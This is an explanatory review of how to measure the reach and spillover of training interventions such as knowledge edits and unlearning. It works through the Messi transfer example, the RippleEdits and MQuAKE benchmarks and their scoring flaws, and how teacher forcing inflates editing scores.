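# Using inference distance to audit how far a training intervention reaches

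## What it means to measure how far a change in training reaches

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers often alter these weights later, for example to correct an outdated fact or to make the model less likely to flatter users. A deliberate change like this is a training intervention, and the fact, topic, behaviour or value that the developer wants to change is its target. Because the model uses the same weights for every answer, an intervention rarely changes only its target. Some of the further changes are welcome and even necessary, while others damage the model.

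One way to tell them apart is to ask the model the same questions before and after the intervention, starting with the target and moving outwards, and compare the answers. These questions or tasks are called probes. Researchers have built several benchmarks like this for edited facts. No established test like this exists for behaviours and values, and a general audit is still only a proposal, though existing work supplies most of its parts.

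### One edit, five probes

The footballer Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami in 2023. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses the transfer to illustrate what else should change when a model is edited. Suppose a developer edits a model whose training ended before the move so that it names the new club. Some probes are close to that edit, and others are further away.

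| Hops | Probe | Fact to add | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | For which club does Messi play? | None | Paris Saint-Germain | Inter Miami |
| 1 | Which country is home to Messi's club? | Inter Miami's home country is the United States | France | United States |
| 2 | What is the capital of the country that is home to Messi's club? | The capital of the United States is Washington | Paris | Washington |
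| 3 | On which river stands the capital of the country that is home to Messi's club? | Washington stands on the Potomac | Seine | Potomac |
| None | What is Messi's birthplace? | The edit has no bearing on it | Rosario | Rosario |

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Lionel Messi, plays for, Inter Miami). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. Triples form a chain when the object of one is the subject of the next, as Inter Miami is in the second row of the table. A hop is one fact that someone must add to the target to answer a probe, and a probe's inference distance is its number of hops. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, instead count every fact in the chain, including the edited one. After an edit to the name of the British Prime Minister, they class "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?"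 as a two-hop question, but it is one hop from the target under the definition used here.

A set of statements entails a further statement if that statement cannot be false while all of them are true. The statement naming Messi's new club, together with the three added facts, entails that the river is the Potomac. Semantic distance is how unlike two topics are in meaning, whether or not one bears logically on the other. Software usually estimates it by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. "For which club does Marquinhos play?" is very close in meaning to the question about Messi, since Marquinhos was his teammate in Paris, but Messi's departure doesn't affect the answer. The question about the river is much further away in meaning, yet its answer has to change.

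### The interventions

The most narrowly targeted interventions write a fact directly into the weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presents Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats one layer in the middle of the network as a lookup table. An internal signal for the subject (the key) retrieves a signal for what the model has stored about it (the value). ROME computes a new value that makes the model produce the desired answer. It then chooses the new weight matrix Ŵ that minimises ‖ŴK − V‖, the error on the old keys K and values V, while mapping the new key exactly to the new value. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents MEMIT, which spreads the change over a range of layers and handles thousands of facts at once. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, gave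 the new answer 96.7 per cent of the time, compared with 21.0 per cent when ROME was applied to one fact after another.

Other interventions work through examples. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on a small, chosen set of texts. Preference training adjusts the model to produce more of the kind of answer that people, or another model, preferred when comparing answers. In synthetic document fine-tuning, the developer generates many documents, such as news items and textbook passages, that treat a chosen claim as true, and trains the model on them. Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge of a topic.

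### Three older checks, and the gap between them

Research on editing settled early on three checks: whether the edited model gives the new answer, whether it still does so when the question is reworded, and whether unrelated facts stay intact. *Locating and Editing* calls these efficacy, generalization and specificity, while *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) calls them reliability, generalizability and locality.

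Meng and colleagues turned the checks into scores using CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false facts to insert. An edit counts as effective if the edited model assigns the new object a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score applies the same comparison to reworded prompts. The specificity score uses neighbouring subjects for which the old object is correct, and tests whether the edited model still assigns the old object the higher probability. In the Messi case, those neighbours would be other Paris players. On GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, ROME scored 100.0 per cent for efficacy, 96.4 for paraphrase and 75.4 for specificity, compared with a specificity score of 78.1 for the unedited model.

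Measured specificity depends heavily on which facts are chosen as the ones that should not change. An older question-answering dataset, zsRE, tests specificity with facts drawn at random. On those facts, plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL looked harmless, with accuracy falling only from 24.2 to 23.2 per cent. On CounterFact's neighbours, the score fell from 78.1 to 40.4. A model can start to assign the new object to every subject of the same kind, and random questions about other things will rarely reveal it.

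The three checks are still in everyday use. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) compares editors after 2,000 successive edits and finds that GRACE, which stores edits in a separate memory without changing the weights, is the best at leaving unrelated inputs unaffected but poor at recognising paraphrases. The checks therefore do distinguish between methods, but recall and paraphrase test only the top row of the Messi table, and specificity tests only the bottom one. None of them tests the rows for one, two and three hops, so an edited model could pass all three checks and still place Messi's club in France.

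A change can fail to carry over even at zero hops, where the question requires no additional fact. Meng and colleagues report that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so the statement that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark and the same statement starting from Seattle need separate edits. Similarly, a model that correctly names Messi's club may fail to list Messi among Inter Miami's players.

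Later evaluations have begun to fill the gap. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) adds a check called portability, which tests the implications of an edit. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports the three old scores alongside separate ones for propagation (whether the consequences changed) and preservation (whether the rest stayed the same). These scores still divide probes into those whose answers should change and those whose answers should not.

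### Graded relevance

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, faced the same limitation. To compare two search engines, they need documents that people have judged for relevance to each query. If the judgements are yes-or-no, an engine that finds the one article devoted to the subject gets the same credit as one that finds a passing mention. Some test collections in the 1960s already used five grades of relevance, from a complete answer to no interest.

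In *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) built their measures on four grades of relevance. A document scores 0 if it is not about the subject, 1 if it mentions the subject in passing, 2 if it discusses the subject briefly and 3 if the subject is its main theme. Adding the scores from the top of the result list gives the gain so far, and dividing that by the gain of a perfect ordering gives the share of the ideal that the search engine achieved. In their worked example, the first five results score 3, 2, 3, 0 and 0, for a total of 8. The best possible five would have scored 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, for a total of 13, so the engine's share is 0.62.

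Both ideas also apply to training interventions. Graded relevance is then a label, on an ordered scale, for how much the answer to a probe should change. Reach at a given distance is the share of the required change that occurs. Spillover is change in answers that should have stayed the same. It needs a separate score because the required change for those answers is zero, and a share of zero is undefined.

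The borrowed grades are ordinal, so a 3 ranks above a 2 but isn't necessarily three times as much as a 1. Järvelin and Kekäläinen tried weights of 0, 1, 10 and 100 in place of the plain grades and conceded that any particular weighting is hard to justify. The weights in an audit are arbitrary in the same way, so the audit should report whether its conclusions hold under different weights.

The term "graded relevance" seems to be new for training interventions. A few searches of the preprint literature found no earlier use, which is weak evidence that there is none. Some work comes close, such as *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (2024), which has GPT-4 rate from 1 to 5 how similar a model's answers to out-of-scope questions are before and after an edit. This scale measures how much the answers changed, but the paper assumes in advance that they should not change at all.

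Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, come closer with an editor that scores the relevance of each edit to each question from 0 to 1. But they train the scorer on yes-or-no labels, so the score estimates the probability that a question falls within the scope of the edit. A score of 0.6 means the question is probably in scope, and because the threshold is 0.5, the editor applies the edit in full.

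### Distance is not required change

A probe's distance from the target and how much its answer should change are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Mitchell and colleagues already separated them for semantic distance. Their hard in-scope probes require some reasoning, and the answers to them must change. For example, after an edit making Boris Johnson the British Prime Minister, a model should judge it false that Theresa May holds the office. Their hard out-of-scope probes resemble the edit, but the answers to them must not change. If the edit reclassifies one warship, the USS Lawrence, the model should still give the same class for the USS Sumner.

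Inference distance also doesn't determine how much an answer should change. The Potomac is three hops from Messi's new club and the club's country is one hop away, but both answers should switch completely because every link involved is certain. Messi's country of residence is also one hop away, through the general fact that footballers live near their clubs. That fact has exceptions, so the probability of the new country should rise a lot but stop short of certainty. Cohen and colleagues first list the country of residence among the facts that the edit modifies, and later write more cautiously that a change of team "might" affect it.

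People confuse distance with required change because the two tend to go together. Suppose each link in a chain has a 0.9 probability of holding, given that the earlier links hold. A chain of three links then holds with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73, and a chain of ten with probability of about 0.35. If every link were certain, the probability would stay at 1 however long the chain grew. The probability falls only because of doubtful links, and we can't tell which links are doubtful by counting them.

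For a merely probable consequence, the correct shift is in principle Bayesian. It is the difference between the statement's probability before the new information and its probability afterwards, given everything else one believes. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) explains why that number is so hard to get. Suppose we tell a model that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate and ask how likely the species is to be venomous. Most people have no idea, experts may reasonably disagree, and if the judgements fall into two groups, an average represents neither.

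The number also depends on background beliefs, which differ between models. And an edit is a bare triple without context, so it doesn't show whether Messi has changed clubs or the old record was a mistake. The correct answer to "For which club did Messi play in 2022?" depends on which is true.

Hase and colleagues avoided the labelling problem by building a small world in which the right answer can be computed. They took entities and relations from the knowledge base Wikidata and specified by hand how some properties make others likely. For example, a person who studied at a school of architecture is probably an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. After each edit, they used the Bayesian model to compute the exact probability that every related statement should have. The edited language model's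 probabilities consistently differed from these.

That is the closest thing the subject has to a gold standard, but it exists only for an artificial world. For real topics, a coarse ordered label such as "fully", "largely", "slightly" or "not at all" is better because it doesn't imply more precision than the judges have.

### What the ideal curve looks like

A reach curve plots measured change against distance from the target. The curve is easier to interpret if the reader knows what curve a perfect intervention would have produced, which depends on the kind of target.

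For an edited fact, the ideal curve over strict entailments is flat at its maximum, because every answer should change whether it is one hop away or ten. The curve for facts on which the edit has no bearing should be flat at zero. Consequences that are only probable fall between the two, each at its own level, and are lower on average as uncertain inferences accumulate. If these groups were combined into one curve, a decline could mean either that the edit failed to spread or that the model was rightly uncertain about distant consequences.

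Unlearning should make accuracy fall sharply across the whole removed topic (to the level of guessing on multiple-choice questions) and leave accuracy just outside the topic unchanged. *RWKU* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning, tests this boundary with "neighboring knowledge", which is closely related to the removed material but not wholly part of it, and counts any loss there as a side effect. Distance here is semantic, because removing a topic gives the model no new premise to reason from.

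Where the cliff should be depends on what the developer wants to remove. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two aims that usually share a name. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples and is judged against a model retrained without them. That model may well answer questions about the missing examples correctly because it learned enough from similar ones, in which case the ideal curve stays close to zero. Unlearning, in the paper's stricter sense, removes a whole concept and is judged against a model that never saw any instance of it.

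That stricter standard is hard to reconcile with the cliff. A model that had never read anything about viruses would probably be somewhat worse at immunology too, so its curve would slope, whereas *RWKU* calls for a sharp drop. *RippleBench* (2025), which groups questions by their semantic distance from a removed topic, raises the related difficulty that models can reassemble a removed capability from harmless fragments of knowledge, so a clean removal would have to take the fragments too. Some loss near the edge may be unavoidable if the removal is thorough. The curve doesn't show whether to label that loss required change or spillover, which depends on the purpose of the removal.

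There is no established standard for how far a change in a value should reach, so any ideal has to be argued for. Suppose a developer uses medical conversations to train a model to admit when it is unsure. If the aim is a general value, the change should be just as large in questions about tenancy law or car repair, wherever the model is unsure. It should be absent wherever the model has good grounds for confidence, including in medicine. The ideal is therefore a plateau across every situation in which the value is at stake and zero everywhere else, regardless of semantic distance from the training examples. A developer who wanted only a narrow behaviour, such as extra caution about drug doses, would instead hope for a cliff, with the change dropping off sharply outside that topic.

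Cases where values compete get intermediate grades. For example, someone giving first aid needs an instruction more than an account of the model's doubts, and reasonable people will differ over how much candour the training should have added there. The developer has to label such cases before training begins, because afterwards it is too easy to decide that whatever the model does was intended.

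## RippleEdits: six tests within two steps of an edited fact

Cohen and colleagues, who supplied the Messi example, treat a model's knowledge as a graph of triples. An edit δ changes one triple, and its ripple effect R(δ) is the set of further triples that the model must add, alter or delete so that the graph describes the world after the edit. The size of that set, |R(δ)|, is the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France is severe because it also changes the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in Rome. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling changes far fewer triples.

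Nobody can list every ripple effect of an edit on a real model, so Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark that samples the effects close to the edit with six kinds of test.

### Six tests on one edit

Their running example adds Nicholas Carminowe to Prince's siblings. People can have several siblings, so the edit adds an object without replacing the existing ones. The table fills in the example with details from *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025).

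| Test | Probe | Answer to look for | Hops | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Prince | 0 | Reach |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Member of Parliament | 1 | Reach |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe | 1 | Reach |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe | 1 | Reach |
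| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Nicholas Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson | None | Spillover |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Mattie Shaw | None | Spillover |

Logical generalization applies rules about relations. This probe needs no further fact because siblinghood is symmetric, but other rules do need one. For example, if a person gets a new mother, her other children become that person's siblings. In compositionality I, the chain continues from the new object to one of its properties. In compositionality II, the chain starts from something else, here a record label, and passes through the subject to the new object. The answer to a compositionality II probe is therefore always the object that the edit inserted, which matters for scoring.

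RippleEdits tests only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object. Like MQuAKE, it counts the edited fact as a step, so its two-hop composition probes are one hop from the target.

### How the edits and probes were made

The facts come from Wikidata, in three sets. The 2,000 recent edits are facts that contributors entered or changed during a 250-day period after July 2022, too late for older models to have learned them. For the 1,000 random edits, Cohen and colleagues sorted entities into ten groups by how many triples Wikidata holds about them and sampled from every group. For the 1,000 popular edits, the subject's Wikipedia page had to be among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022. The random and popular edits are deliberately false. They replace the true object with another of the same type, such as London instead of Paris as the capital of France.

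These groups add up to 4,000 edits, although the abstract gives 5,000. Liu and colleagues worked with 4,686 from the released data.

The probes depend on rules that Cohen and colleagues wrote by hand for 54 relations. For each relation, they listed the other relations that depend on it. The list for "mother" includes sibling, aunt and uncle. A rule for each listed relation gives the new answers for the logical generalization probes. Any other fact about the subject becomes a relation-specificity probe if its relation is among the 54 but not on the list, and its answer must stay the same after the edit. An edit has between 19 and 27 probes on average, but only about half of the edits have a preservation probe.

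A manual check of 200 probes found that all were sound and 98.5 per cent were grammatical. "Sound" meant only that the types matched; a probe asking for the capital of a person, for example, would have failed. The check didn't establish that the expected answers follow from the edits.

### Results on models from 2019 to 2023

Before scoring, Cohen and colleagues dropped every edit that had failed and every probe that the model had answered wrongly before the edit. This keeps earlier errors from counting as failed ripples, but it also means that each model is scored on a different set of probes. The share of probes kept ranged from 29 per cent for GPT-2 XL on recent edits to 94 per cent for GPT-3 on popular ones.

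They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to adjust the gradient of a training step so that the change stays local. For comparison they used in-context editing, which leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". It isn't a training intervention, but it shows what the same model can do with the fact in front of it. These are the percentages of correct answers for popular edits:

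| Model | Method | Aliasing | Comp. I | Comp. II | Logical gen. | Relation spec. | Preservation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100 | 46.4 | 21.8 | 5.7 | 18.5 | 100 | 48.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 100 | 45.2 | 21.2 | 6.7 | 24.3 | 100 | 49.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 100 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 25.9 | 21.2 | 100 | 43.9 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 98.6 | 44.1 | 21.0 | 5.5 | 22.3 | 99.0 | 48.4 |
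| GPT-J | MEMIT | 100 | 45.9 | 23.7 | 7.0 | 24.8 | 100 | 50.2 |
| GPT-NeoX | ROME | 100 | 29.4 | 41.6 | 36.4 | 50.8 | 100 | 59.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | In context | 100 | 92.4 | 40.1 | 37.5 | 74.4 | 100 | 74.1 |
| LLaMA | ROME | 100 | 37.4 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 20.6 | 100 | 49.4 |
| LLaMA | In context | 100 | 85.1 | 67.6 | 57.2 | 78.0 | 100 | 81.3 |
| GPT-3 | In context | 100 | 86.1 | 65.6 | 31.0 | 83.8 | 100 | 77.7 |

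The averages make the editors look better than they are. ROME's average of 48.7 on GPT-2 XL includes perfect scores for aliasing and preservation. Its mean over logical generalization and the two composition tests is 24.6. The average also combines tests of reach with tests of spillover, so a gain in one can hide a loss in the other.

The number of hops explains little of the variation in scores. With ROME on GPT-J, the scores for aliasing and the two composition tests range from 98.6 to 21.0, although all three sets of probes are one hop from the target. Logical generalization includes probes at zero hops and scored only 5.5. A reach curve drawn from these results would need a separate line for each kind of inference.

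In-context editing beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA, averaged over the three groups of edits. On recent edits to GPT-NeoX, however, ROME scored higher, with 71.4 to in-context editing's 69.9.

Larger models did better, though unevenly. ROME's average over the three groups was 50.6 on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights), 53.0 on LLaMA (7 billion) and 63.1 on GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Size did not help in the same way when the fact was in the prompt, where LLaMA outscored the far larger GPT-3 on popular edits. One reason is that GPT-3 declined to answer more often, on 49 per cent of a sample of logical-generalization probes compared with 28 per cent for LLaMA.

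The popularity of the subject made a large difference. On GPT-J, ROME's logical generalization score was 53.8 for random edits and 5.5 for popular ones, while its preservation score rose from 15.2 to 99.0. Cohen and colleagues suggest that edits to popular subjects are more severe because more facts depend on those subjects. That is plausible, but they used popularity as a proxy for severity and did not measure severity directly. Their filter also kept 34 per cent of GPT-J's probes for random edits and 76 per cent for popular ones, so the scores for the two groups come from differently selected questions.

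They also read 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and method. When ROME failed on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer 20.5 per cent of the time. It declined to answer in 45 per cent of cases, and in the remaining 34.5 per cent it named a wrong object or produced unrelated text. An audit that counted every changed answer as reach would therefore count a good deal of damage as reach.

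### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Those results are now dated, but researchers still use the benchmark. They score it in different ways, so the later numbers can't be compared directly with the old ones or with each other.

The closest repeat is in *SUIT* (2025), which tests 100 popular edits. AlphaEdit, a newer editor that confines the weight change to directions meant to leave stored knowledge unchanged, scored 21.0 per cent on logical generalization, 48.2 on compositionality I and zero on compositionality II. It scored perfectly on aliasing and preservation. The paper's own method did about the same on the first three tests, with 25.7, 49.7 and zero. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also starts from 100 popular edits but keeps only the successful ones, which leaves between 18 and 99 depending on the condition. Scores from such different subsets are hard to compare.

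*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher scores for logical generalization. On two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary methods scored between 16.5 and 23.7 per cent, and the paper's own procedure raised this to between 55.6 and 65.7 per cent. The procedure extracts logical rules from Wikidata, uses them to work out which other facts an edit should change, and edits those facts as well. Because it edits the consequences directly, the higher scores show that the rules predict the tested facts well, but not that a single edit spreads any further.

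The same caution applies to *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave every method the neighbouring facts to edit. Under that protocol MEMIT scored 58.3 on logical generalization with the eight-billion-weight Llama 3, whereas Dong and colleagues measured 18.6 when MEMIT edited only the original fact. Huang and colleagues' own method scored 72.1. They also measured reach and spillover separately for five earlier editors on GPT-J. On average, the edits changed 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed, but also corrupted 64.7 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same.

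Some of the apparent reach is copying. Liu and colleagues found that the answer appears word for word in the edit for 31.9 per cent of their test probes, including every aliasing and compositionality II probe. When they simply trained Llama-3.2-1B on the sentence stating the new fact, its score rose from 11.6 to 76.0 on reach probes whose answer appears in the edit, but fell from 9.2 to 7.8 on the other reach probes. A model that outputs the new object whenever the subject comes up will pass many of these tests without inferring anything.

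PropMEND trains a second network on thousands of edits and their consequences. This network reshapes the gradient so that editing a fact also updates its consequences. PropMEND scored 22.4 on the probes that copying can't solve, level with putting the fact in the prompt and well above MEMIT's 12.7. Liu and colleagues then built a cleaner test around well-known entities. On this test, PropMEND scored 64.0 on the kinds of question it had trained on, but 17.7 when both the entities and the relations were new.

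Word matching can also inflate preservation scores. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the unedited model scored 51.1 on preservation when a program searched the text for a valid answer, but 10.4 when another language model judged the answers. The program had often found the valid answer inside the question. Some of the perfect preservation scores from 2023 may have the same cause.

In-context editing has kept its lead. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* compares methods on the same 100 edits. Supplying the fact in the prompt scored 39.6 per cent on GPT-J and 43.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, against 13.1 and 14.5 for ROME. The unedited Qwen model scored 15.2, so ROME produced no gain on Qwen.

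Not every paper that uses RippleEdits reports its six tests. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports an average of 74.27 for its method on Mistral-7B, ahead of AlphaEdit's 72.81, but the average includes only the older scores for efficacy, generalization and specificity. Those scores don't show whether any consequence of an edit changed.

### Where the rules run out

The hand-written rules determine which answers should change, and they sometimes conflict with the examples. Cohen and colleagues illustrate relation specificity by stating that a new sibling should not change who Prince's mother is. But they illustrate their rules for logical generalization by stating that a person has the same mother as their sibling, which would give Prince the mother of Nicholas Carminowe. Dong and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity with fathers. If an edit makes two people siblings, either could take the other's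 father, and the edit doesn't determine which. The benchmark also treats every unlisted relation as one that must not change, so if a real dependency is missing from the list, a correct update counts as damage.

The expected answers also rely on intermediate facts from Wikidata, which the model may not share. A model that places a university in the wrong city will fail a probe about the university's graduates even if the edit spread perfectly. In Dong and colleagues' tests of a MEMIT variant on Llama-3-8B, missing knowledge explained little of the failure on logical generalization or composition. Removing the probes whose intermediate facts the model lacked raised the logical generalization score only from 19.3 to 19.5 and the composition score only from 33.2 to 34.6. Writing the intermediate fact into the prompt about doubled the composition score, to 68.4, but raised logical generalization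 only to 33.1.

The probes stop at two steps, so they can't show whether reach fades along a longer chain, which MQuAKE was built to test. Coverage of spillover is even narrower, since both spillover tests use questions about the edited subject. Cohen and colleagues point out that changing the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, and that RippleEdits doesn't check this. The rules also leave out consequences that are merely probable, such as a footballer's country of residence after a transfer.

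Other changes follow no formal relation between facts. Unlearning researchers look for these changes by semantic distance, and some researchers explain them by the similarity of the gradients that two facts produce in training. If an edit about Prince made a model less accurate about other singers, no rule in RippleEdits would generate a probe to reveal it.

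## MQuAKE: chains of two to four facts, and the errors found in them

RippleEdits stops two steps from the edited fact. MQuAKE, which Zhong and colleagues published the same year, uses questions that each depend on a chain of two to four facts. An edit anywhere along the chain can change the final answer. MQuAKE became the usual test of whether edits carry through long chains, but researchers later found that up to a third of the expected answers in its most-used subset could be wrong, depending on how many edits a model received at once.

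### How an item is built

Zhong and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, limited to 37 relations and the most common fifth of entities, and linked them into chains. They asked GPT-J about each fact separately and discarded any chain containing a fact it could not recall. In the remaining chains, they replaced the object of one or more facts with another object of the same kind. They used GPT-3.5 to write three versions of the question for each chain.

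One item about the film WALL-E has two edits. One makes the engineer James Watt the film's creator, and the other moves the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters in.

| Link in the chain | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Creator of WALL-E | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| That person's employer | Pixar | University of Glasgow |
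| That employer's headquarters | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

The original chain never reaches Glasgow, so the edit to the university's headquarters matters only if the other edit has sent the chain through Watt. The model should answer Glasgow if only the film edit succeeds, and still answer Emeryville if only the university edit succeeds, but both answers count as wrong.

MQuAKE calls this a three-hop question, but its inference distance is one, because the two edits together are the target and Watt's employer is the only fact the model has to add. If every fact in a chain is an edit, the distance is zero however long the chain is, although the model still has to join the facts.

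The scoring rule is lenient: an item counts as correct if the model answers at least one of its three wordings correctly. A model with an independent 20 per cent chance on each wording would pass 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, of the items. The real gain is smaller, because a model's answers to rewordings of the same question tend to agree. *DeepEdit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the same benchmark but scored only the first wording, so its scores still aren't comparable with those under the lenient rule.

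### GPT-J before and after editing

Before any edit, GPT-J answered 40.5 per cent of the multi-hop questions correctly. After editing, it gave the new correct answer to 7.4 per cent with ROME and 7.0 per cent with MEMIT. Yet when asked about the edits directly, the edited models recalled 88.3 and 96.2 per cent of them respectively, so both editors would have passed the older test of whether an edit worked.

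Written reasoning helped the edited models somewhat. In the 2023 version of the paper, which used a slightly different set of items, it raised the score from 7.6 to 18.1 per cent for ROME and from 8.1 to 12.3 per cent for MEMIT. It did not help the unedited model, which scored 43.4 per cent without it and 42.1 per cent with it. Even with written reasoning, both edited models scored less than half as high as the unedited model.

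Before any editing, GPT-J failed on about 60% of the questions, even though it could recall every fact in the original chains. Low scores after an edit therefore reflect both failures of the editing method and the model's difficulty in combining facts it can recall.

### Errors in the expected answers

A different group, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), audited the benchmark in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*. They focused on the subset of 3,000 items with false edits that most researchers use, and on MQuAKE-T, a separate set of 1,868 items based on real changes over time.

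The worst problem appears when a model receives the edits from many items together, because one item's edit can make another item's expected answer wrong. One item asks who created the official language of the city where the Finnish politician Matti Vanhanen worked. Its edit changes Helsinki's official language from Finnish to Black Speech, so the expected answer is J. R. R. Tolkien. Another item asks who created the official language of the city where the games company Housemarque has its headquarters, which is also Helsinki. Its edit makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish, so the expected answer is Shakespeare. A model that had learned both edits should answer Tolkien to both questions, but its second answer would count as wrong.

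These conflicts become more common as testers apply more edits at once. When testers apply the edits from 100 items, 14 of those items have a wrong expected answer. With 1,000 items the number is 265, and with all 3,000 it is 998, or about a third. Wang and colleagues had already reported the 998 faulty items and released the other 2,002 as a separate benchmark. The conflicts can't arise when testers apply and test one item's edits at a time, as Zhong and colleagues did for the GPT-J scores above.

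Another 672 items have incomplete questions. One chain runs from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer, and then to the employer's religion, but all three wordings of the question ask only for Mohler's own religion. Editing the employer should change the chain's expected answer, but it has no bearing on the question the model is given. A correct answer to that question would look as if the edit had failed to spread.

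The audit's abstract also gives a much higher error rate, up to 76 per cent, which comes from conflicts between edited and unedited items. For example, one item's edit makes the Indian actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen. The listed answer to an unedited item about the continent of Haasan's country of citizenship is still Asia, although it should now be North America. When testers edit 100 items, such conflicts affect 1,421 of the 1,868 items in MQuAKE-T (76 per cent) and 2,013 of the 3,000 in the main subset.

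These conflicts affect scores only if testers also score the unedited items. The auditors point out that the original protocol scored only edited ones, so the 76 per cent does not apply to results obtained that way. They still argue for scoring both, because an editor could do well on edited questions while ruining the answers to everything else. Scoring both would add a test of spillover to a benchmark that otherwise measures only reach, but testers would first have to work out which supposedly unrelated answers the edits should change.

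To see how much the errors distorted scores, the auditors used their own method, GWalk, which does not change the model's weights and looks up each step of a question in a stored graph of edited facts. With Llama-3.1-8B and the edits from all 3,000 items, GWalk scored 39.6 per cent on the original subset and 71.5 per cent on the corrected one. Removing only the conflicts between edited items raised the score to 71.4 per cent, while rewriting only the incomplete questions raised it to 45.1 per cent.

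Weaker methods gained little from the corrections. MeLLo, a prompting method that Zhong and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, moved from 14.4 to 14.6 per cent on Vicuna-7B with 1,000 items edited, while GWalk rose from 36.1 to 57.4 per cent in the same setting. Correcting the wrong answers therefore widened the gap between the two methods from 21.7 to 42.8 percentage points.

### Methods fitted to the benchmark

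Some methods also use features specific to MQuAKE. RAE and GLAME look up facts in Wikidata, the source of the benchmark's facts. PokeMQA trains some of its components on the 6,218 items outside the main subset, which use the same 37 relations as the items inside it. The auditors left open whether these choices give an unfair advantage.

PokeMQA seems to do much worse on questions it wasn't trained on. One comparison used 6,334 items whose edits don't conflict, divided into training and test portions. On Vicuna-7B, with all the edits in place, PokeMQA answered 30.8 per cent of the training questions correctly but only 3.3 per cent of the test questions. The test questions are also harder, since GWalk, which needs no training, scored 62.1 per cent on the training portion and 44.6 per cent on the test portion. But GWalk's score fell by less than a third, while PokeMQA's fell by about nine tenths.

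Zhong and colleagues confirmed the audit's findings and repaired their 3,000-item subset in September 2024, removing the conflicts between edited items. The auditors counted 633 incomplete questions and 17 duplicates that remained. They also found that when testers edit 100 items, 1,643 of the unedited items still have the wrong expected answer. The version, the number of simultaneous edits and the treatment of unedited items all affect the score, so a study that names only "MQuAKE" leaves out important information.

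The auditors' main correction goes further, but it hides conflicting edits from the model each time the model answers a question, which is possible only when a method stores its edits outside the weights. For training interventions, they recommend the 6,334 compatible items instead. On that set, ROME scored below 1 per cent on all three models they tried it on, even when they edited only 100 items.

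### How scoring rules inflate results

A score can be misleading even when the expected answers are correct. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on Llama 2, using ordinary questions that the model had answered wrongly before editing. The methods averaged 96.8 per cent under the usual scoring and 38.5 per cent when the model had to produce its answers unaided.

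The usual procedure, called teacher forcing, gives the model the correct preceding tokens (words or parts of words) at every step and checks whether it predicts the next one. One example asks who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy", and the inserted answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". The model first wrongly predicts "Beyoncé". The tester then supplies the correct "BC", and the model predicts "Jean". It matches three of the five words in total and scores 60 per cent. Without the supplied tokens, the same model names Beyoncé as the writer.

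Teacher forcing also reveals how long the answer should be, so scoring stops at that length and the tester never sees what the model would have added. When asked who was the first woman nominated to the upper house of India's parliament, one edited model gave the inserted answer, Mary Kom, but then added that Kom was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics.

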